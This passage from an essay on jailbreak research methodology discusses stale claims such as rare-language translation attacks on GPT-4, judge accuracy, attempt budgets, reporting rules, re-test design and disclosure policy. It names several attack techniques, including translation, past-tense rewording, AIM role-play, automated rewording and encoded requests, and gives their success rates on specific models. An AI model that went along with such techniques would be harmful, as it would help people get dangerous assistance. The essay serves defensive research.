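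There are also counterexamples. Souly and colleagues published their criticism of jailbreak scoring together with a new benchmark, in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. *Jailbreak Foundry* likewise presents its reproductions as part of a new system. Perhaps researchers can get credit for checking old claims if they also build something that others will use. A short paper reporting only that plain translation no longer works on a certain model might be harder to publish, although nobody seems to have measured this.

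Old attacks also stay in use because they are convenient for comparison. Rando writes that researchers still evaluate robustness with the original machine-searched suffix attack rather than its slightly improved successors. The essay gives no count, but the practice would be understandable, since the attack is famous, its code is public, and reviewers recognise it. It is also easy to defend against on models where it had mostly stopped working by 2024.

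### The case for keeping old warnings

People who work in security have good reasons to keep repeating an old warning. An attacker needs only one open route, so a single success is enough to prove that a weakness exists. A later failure proves much less, because the attack may have failed through bad luck, poor code or a narrow patch, and Rando notes that patches often leave the underlying weakness in place. The 2025 past-tense test fits this view, since the wording still raised success rates on leading models more than a year after its publication.

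Following an outdated warning also seems to do little harm, and it is clearly a better mistake than ignoring a valid one. If the warning about rare languages is out of date, a developer who heeds it wastes a few days of testing, but if it is still true, ignoring it could let many users get harmful help.

Averages can also hide the worst cases, which matter most. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) illustrates this with older results for four models in up to ten languages. Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.6, but scored lower in its worst language than PaLM 2 did in its own. An exaggerated claim that rare languages are dangerous might at least lead developers to look for such cases.

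The claim may also have helped people whom safety research neglects. The 2025 review covers nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops on language technology. The reviewers discarded 28% of them as unrelated to safety. In the rest, English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while all papers that covered other languages did.

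Developers showed a similar gap. Of 24 leading models with a published report, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and testing. Two of the reviewers had also worked on the 2023 rare-language study, so they are hardly neutral about its importance, but their counts don't depend on how important the study is.

It is harder to show that the 79% figure changed any of this. The table gives the number of safety papers in the review by year.

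| Year | English only | Other languages or several | Share not English-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

The number of papers on languages other than English more than quadrupled in the year after the rare-language result, but so did the number of English-only papers. The gap widened in absolute numbers, as the review describes, but the share of papers on other languages hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Any extra attention the result drew to neglected languages was not enough to raise their share of the field. The result may still have influenced developers, or kept that share from falling.

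### What outdated warnings cost

A single successful attack proves a weakness only in the model tested. The 2023 experiment proved that GPT-4 had one, but GPT-4 is offline and no longer needs defending. The experiment doesn't show whether its successors share the weakness, and re-tests of several suggest that plain translation gives little or no advantage in the languages tried.

The argument that precaution has little downside holds for testing but less well for changes to the model. For example, the training that made GPT-3.5 Turbo fully resistant to harmful requests phrased in the past tense also made it refuse many more acceptable requests. A developer who adds such training to fix a weakness the model no longer has makes the model less useful without making it safer.

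A folk belief can also direct attention to the wrong variable. The belief about rare languages suggests that developers should test the languages with the least text online. However, Yong and colleagues' review cites a study in which models refused harmful requests in standard Arabic script but answered them when they were spelled informally in Latin letters. Arabic has plenty of text online, so a test plan based on rarity would probably miss this. It would also miss the large effects of combining translation with another jailbreak, because those effects don't line up with how rare the language is. Nobody has measured how much defence work is misdirected in this way.

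The harm done by weak baselines is better documented, though the clearest example comes from another field. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2021 re-examination of deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. It covered more than 16 prominent publications from the previous six years and found that many of the new methods were not the improvements they had seemed to be. In jailbreak research, a new attack can look impressive when compared with an old one that newer models already resist, and a new defence can look strong when tested against that old attack.

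The most serious consequence is false confidence after a famous attack fails. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 of their rebuilt attacks on ten models, using AdvBench and a GPT-4o judge. One attack, in which a second model repeatedly rewords the request, had succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o in the reproduction test but succeeded on none with GPT-5.1. Five other attacks also failed on every request to GPT-5.1, but a different one succeeded on 94%.

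The danger is clearer with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The 30 attacks had an average success rate of only 9%. Half never worked and only five succeeded on at least 20% of requests, but one succeeded on 82%. A tester who picked three attacks at random would miss all five of the most successful ones about 57% of the time, and one who picked ten would still miss all five about 11% of the time.

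These rates depend on a single judge, and the attacks had different limits on the number of attempts and used settings chosen for older models. Some attacks that never succeeded might work with better settings. That would make the failure of a few well-known attacks even weaker evidence that a model is safe.

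## Reporting and replication rules that would help

Some errors in the history of these claims arose because many readers never saw details that the researchers knew. For example, Yong and colleagues' abstract leaves out conditions that their paper gives in full. Other details, such as how accurately a judge model scores replies in Yoruba, were missing because nobody had measured them. Reporting a known detail costs almost nothing, while checking a judge in several languages can cost thousands of dollars, so it matters which errors each rule would prevent.

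### Eight rules and the errors they would prevent

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts standard statistical methods to tests of language models. The other proposals in this table come from work on jailbreaks, and several have supporters who aren't listed here.

| Rule | Error it would prevent | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Give the exact model version and test date | Applying an old result to a newer model | Maple and colleagues |
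| Define success | Counting a reply as help because it isn't a refusal | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Give every method the same attempt budget | Mistaking extra tries for a better method | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Send unchanged requests equally often | Mistaking repetition for an effect of the wording | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Check the judge against human labels | Counting the judge's mistakes as successes | Chouldechova and colleagues |
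| Save the full replies | Being unable to score a result again | *JailbreakBench* |
| Report results for many settings | Taking the best setting for a typical one | *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* |
| Report margins of error | Mistaking chance for a difference | Miller |

The usual evidence for such a rule is that someone applied it to a real result and the conclusion changed. This shows that the error the rule is meant to prevent does happen, but not that requiring the rule would make later papers more accurate. Nobody seems to have compared jailbreak papers written with and without such a requirement.

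Two results for the AIM role-play template show why the model version matters. AIM succeeded on 56% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but *JailbreakBench* reports that AIM failed on all 100 requests to the January 2024 version. The requests and judges differed, but a change in the model is the most likely reason for such a large fall. If both results were reported only as "GPT-4", they would seem to contradict each other.

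A result can also seem to fail replication because the original study didn't define success clearly. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published success rates when they built the MLCommons benchmark, partly because those studies had counted success in different ways. The benchmark gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for helping the user carry it out. For most types of request, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that explains how to commit a crime is unsafe even if it condemns the crime.

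People may still apply such a detailed definition inconsistently. When nine reviewers scored the same 40 replies, their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scales.

The same benchmark shows why it helps to report results for unchanged requests. Under attack, the models gave unsafe replies at nearly equal rates to requests about violent crime (16.67%) and requests for sexual content (17.67%). For unchanged requests, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. The attacks therefore raised the rate by about 15 percentage points for violent crime and lowered it by almost 3 for sexual content.

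Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing a new jailbreak that gets several tries with an even harder baseline, an existing method that randomly changes the request before each try. Nguyen and colleagues would also like success rates reported across a range of attempt budgets, because a single budget can hide a change in the ranking.

A judge needs to be checked more than once. Maple and colleagues tested theirs on 859 human-labelled replies, where it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have called at least 37.9% of the benchmark's replies unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It called only 11.08% unsafe when requests were unchanged and 18.65% under attack. The judge must therefore have flagged safe replies much less often in the benchmark than in the labelled set, which probably contained more hard cases. A reader who used the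 published error rates to correct the benchmark's results would get a negative estimate of the true unsafe rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and jailbreak method, which would make this problem easier to spot. The data saved from earlier studies wasn't detailed enough for part of their critique, so they had to run new experiments. Saving every reply with its settings and score would let others correct a mistake without repeating the whole study.

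### Reporting many settings

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* has the most detailed evidence that papers should report an attack's results for many settings. One of the attacks it tests gives the target model examples of a code and then sends a harmful request in that code. The researchers tried 36 settings of this attack on 100 requests and reported the share of requests on which at least one setting worked.

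| Model | Best setting | Average setting | Any of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The paper measures how unusual the best setting is with

VSM = (best ASR − average ASR) / best ASR

where VSM stands for variant sensitivity measure. It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. For Mistral-7B it is 0.80, so quoting only the 81% would greatly exaggerate how well the attack usually works.

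The VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. According to the paper, the six settings that did best on Mistral-7B left all 26 letters unchanged, so those requests were apparently in ordinary English. Their average success rate was about 66%, which gives a VSM of only 0.19. The results also don't include unchanged requests sent without the examples, so part of the 81% may reflect how readily Mistral-7B answers harmful requests.

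The last column is hard to interpret because an attacker who tries 36 settings also gets 36 tries. The study doesn't compare this with 36 tries at one setting, so it can't show how much of the rise from 81% to 100% comes from the variety of settings. Reporting many settings is still useful, but it is most useful with a baseline that has the same number of tries at one setting and a list of settings chosen in advance.

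According to the paper, researchers need only report the settings they tried, and many have already tried several in order to choose one. This seems to answer the obvious objection that the rule would require too many tests, and it makes the rule one of the easier ones to follow. The evidence for the rule covers two attack methods on small open-weight models.

### Rewriting the claim about rare languages

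"Rare languages jailbreak GPT-4" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to judge the claim. A full version might read:

In 2023, researchers machine-translated 520 AdvBench requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and sent each translation once to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0. Human annotators found that GPT-4 engaged with 16% to 53% of the requests, depending on the language, compared with 1% in English. It engaged with 79% of the requests in at least one of the four languages. The researchers did not measure how useful the replies were.

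People will shorten this finding, so the researchers should supply an accurate short version: "In 2023, GPT-4 engaged with 16% to 53% of harmful requests in four rare languages, and with 1% in English." This sentence includes the year, the model and a fair comparison, and it is about as easy to repeat as the 79% figure.

The rates also need margins of error. For a success rate p measured on n independent requests, the usual 95% margin is

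margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 79% on 520 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the range is roughly 75.5% to 82.5%. For the 50% that Nguyen and colleagues measured on 50 requests, it is about 14 points, so the range is 36% to 64%. The formula for this margin is inaccurate near 0% and 100%, so the English rate, five successes in 520 requests, needs an exact method, which gives a range of about 0.3% to 2.2%.

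These margins account only for chance in which requests were selected, and they are too narrow if some requests are near-duplicates, as in AdvBench. Miller explains how to widen the margin when questions come in related groups. In a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the simple one. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was about three times the simple one.

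Researchers often neglect these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, a margin reported as 3.5 points should be about 6 to 9. The calculations aren't especially difficult. *evalci* (2026) presents standalone software for them and notes that every method in it is decades old.

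### Designing the re-test

OpenAI has shut down the original model, so researchers can only re-test current ones. They could usefully check whether these models give more help with a harmful request in a rare language than with the same request in English.

The researcher could start with 100 distinct, clearly harmful requests and translate each into the original four languages. Yong and colleagues recommended human translation for later studies, so fluent speakers should at least check the translations. The test also needs harmless requests on the same topics, like those in *JailbreakBench*, which pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one. If a model can't answer harmless questions in Hmong, its failure to give harmful help in Hmong is only weak evidence about its safety training.

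The target models should include an exact version of a leading closed model and an open-weight model that the researcher can keep. A model with a known weakness would also help, such as Olmo-32B, which gave harmful answers to about a quarter of Bengali requests in an earlier test. If Bengali requests never succeed on that model, the researcher should suspect the new pipeline before concluding that translation has stopped working. Running the English requests twice would show how large a gap can arise by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes both kinds of check.

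If a success in any of the four rare languages counts, each English request should get four tries. The original temperature of 0 would make the four English replies almost identical, so the service's default temperature is better. It is also closer to what users encounter. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the results noisier.

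Fluent readers should score each reply in its original language, once by the lenient 2023 definition and once for whether it gives specific, useful help. The first score allows a rough comparison with the old result, and the second measures what matters to an attacker. The harmful requests would produce 800 replies per model. Rating them would cost about $1,500 even at the price Souly and colleagues paid for ratings in English.

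### Why small gaps need large samples

A hundred requests are plenty for detecting a gap like the one in 2023, but far too few for a gap of one or two points. The calculation depends on whether the researcher sends the same requests in both languages. If so, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

Here b is the share of requests that succeed only in the rare language, and c is the share that succeed only in English. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. The formula is a simple case of one in Miller, with one reply per request in each language. The table applies it to three invented overlaps and compares the results with those from using different requests in each language.

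| Success in rare language | Success in English | Success in both | Same requests in both languages | Different requests, per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1% | 1% | under 10 | under 10 |
| 15% | 5% | 3% | about 100 | about 140 |
| 5% | 3% | 2% | about 780 | about 1,500 |

Using the same requests in both languages helps because some requests are easier than others in any language. If the easier requests happened to be in one language, that language would look more dangerous than it is. Comparing the two replies to each request removes this source of noise and, in the last row, roughly halves the number of requests needed.

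The sample still has to be large, because detecting a gap half as big takes about four times as many requests if the noise stays the same. At success rates as low as those in the last row, a test with MultiJail's 315 requests could reliably detect a gap of about 3 points between two languages, but not one of 1 or 2. Adding languages helps less than it seems to, because the same 315 requests appear in each.

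A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two languages are equally safe. The researcher should decide before the test how small a gap would be negligible, say 2 points in either direction. If the confidence interval for the gap then runs from −1.5 to 1.5 points, the result supports the claim that any gap is negligible. If it runs from −5 to 6, an important gap in either direction is still possible, although both results would be reported as "not significant".

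### Archives and shared code

Even if a researcher follows all these rules, others can't check the work if the files disappear. *JailbreakBench* maintains a public archive of jailbreaks, partly because some websites that collected them had gone offline. Its records include each attack's settings and the number of queries. Within two months of its preliminary release, other researchers were using its materials, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5. This suggests that researchers want such an archive, but it doesn't show that using one made their results more accurate.

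The archive's judge is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. It matched human labels on 90.7% of the archive's 300 test examples. GPT-4 matched them on 90.3%, but it was expensive and OpenAI could change it. Choosing the open model was sensible, because many closed models have since gone offline.

Shared code would also spare researchers from rebuilding old attacks and getting them wrong. Fang and colleagues showed that AI can now do most of the rebuilding, so a large library of working attacks is practical.

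### Conference rules and preregistration

Archives don't give anyone a reason to do the checking. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would give researchers a reputable place to publish a failed re-test. Their paper includes a sample submission about a paper that one leading conference had selected for a talk. The proposal is untested, so it can't show how many good corrections would result. Reviewers would also need to check whether the critic's own mistakes caused a failed reproduction.

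Checklists are easier to introduce. A conference could ask for the model version, test date, attempt budget and judge accuracy in jailbreak papers, and reviewers could easily see what is missing. However, a completed checklist doesn't show that the materials work, and Angermeir and colleagues found that shared code is often incomplete. Fang and colleagues note that ordinary peer review is too slow and coarse to detect such failures reliably. An AI system could run the code before publication, which would be a stronger check and would take less than an hour for many attacks.

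Preregistration means publishing the plan for a study before collecting the data. For a re-test of rare languages, researchers would specify whether the main result is the rate for one language or for any of four, how many tries English gets, and how small a gap counts as negligible. This would stop them from choosing the most striking figure afterwards. It would also have exposed the choice of the best of eleven emotional sentences in the EmotionPrompt study.

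Preregistration is less suitable for inventing attacks, which depends on trying things and seeing what works. A researcher could search freely on one set of requests, then preregister a test of the finished attack on another. Preregistration also can't improve a bad judge or a poor set of requests. There seems to be no direct evidence of how much it would help jailbreak research, but for a simple re-test it takes little work beyond writing down the plan.

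### Scheduled re-tests and expiry dates

Researchers could re-test much-cited claims every year or whenever a major model comes out. *JailbreakBench* planned to re-evaluate attacks on closed models periodically. Re-tests are only informative if part of the test stays the same. In an early version of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. The models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed between versions, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as an improvement in safety. Running the old test on a few new models and the new test on a few old ones would make the versions easier to compare.

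Reviews and vulnerability databases could list a "last confirmed" date and the models tested for each claim. When a provider shuts down the last of those models, the entry could change automatically to "not confirmed on any available model". The database entry on rare languages would have changed in October 2026. The entry should remain in the database, because an old weakness may still exist in a newer model. Developers who see the label would know to run a test before relying on the warning or dismissing it.

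### What to publish and what to withhold

The main objection to open archives is that they help people misuse models. *JailbreakBench* argues that the code for most attacks is already public, that search engines can find most of the information the prompts ask for, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. The team also showed its results to leading AI companies before publishing them. The point about search engines is the weakest of these arguments for newer models, since a capable model may explain or combine information in ways a search engine can't.

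Maple and colleagues are more cautious, treating every publication as irreversible and judging it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They publish the scoring rules and each model's overall results, but withhold the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks. Caution is more reasonable for attacks on open-weight models, because nobody can centrally fix copies that people have already downloaded.

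Secrecy helps more when an attack is hard to reinvent. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their finding, then published it in full because anyone with a translation service could reproduce it. Withholding details would have made the result harder to check without protecting anyone for long. Secrecy makes more sense for a complicated automated attack, although the protection may be brief now that AI can rebuild some attacks from the text of a paper.

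Controlled access is a compromise that allows some outside checking, but less than public scrutiny would. The MLCommons team keeps the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. After running the tests, the team noticed that one of the target models had also helped to write some of the attack prompts, which could make that model look more vulnerable than it is. The team disclosed the problem and calculated that it would not change the model's grade. Outsiders could hardly have found the problem themselves, because the team doesn't publish which models wrote the prompts.

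Openness also makes a test easier to beat. Developers can train a model to refuse the published prompts without making it safer in general, and people who design attacks can tailor them to a public judge. *JailbreakBench* forbids entrants from using its judge to build their attacks and reserves the right to inspect suspicious results by hand. MLCommons withholds the details of its judge, so outsiders can't rerun the scoring.

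Using both public and private requests avoids some of this conflict. The MLCommons safety test, on which the jailbreak benchmark builds, has a public practice set and a private official set. If a model does much better on the public requests than on similar private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public ones. When a researcher tests a closed model, the company that runs it receives every prompt, so the private set needs new requests from time to time.

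Once a company retires a model, researchers can rescore its saved replies but can't test it with a new prompt or more attempts. Including an open-weight model in every study would help. *JailbreakBench* suggests that researchers who submit a new attack include results for Vicuna and Llama 2, which anyone can download. These models are too old to show how well the attack would work on a leading system, but someone who rebuilds the attack years later can use them to check that the code still works.
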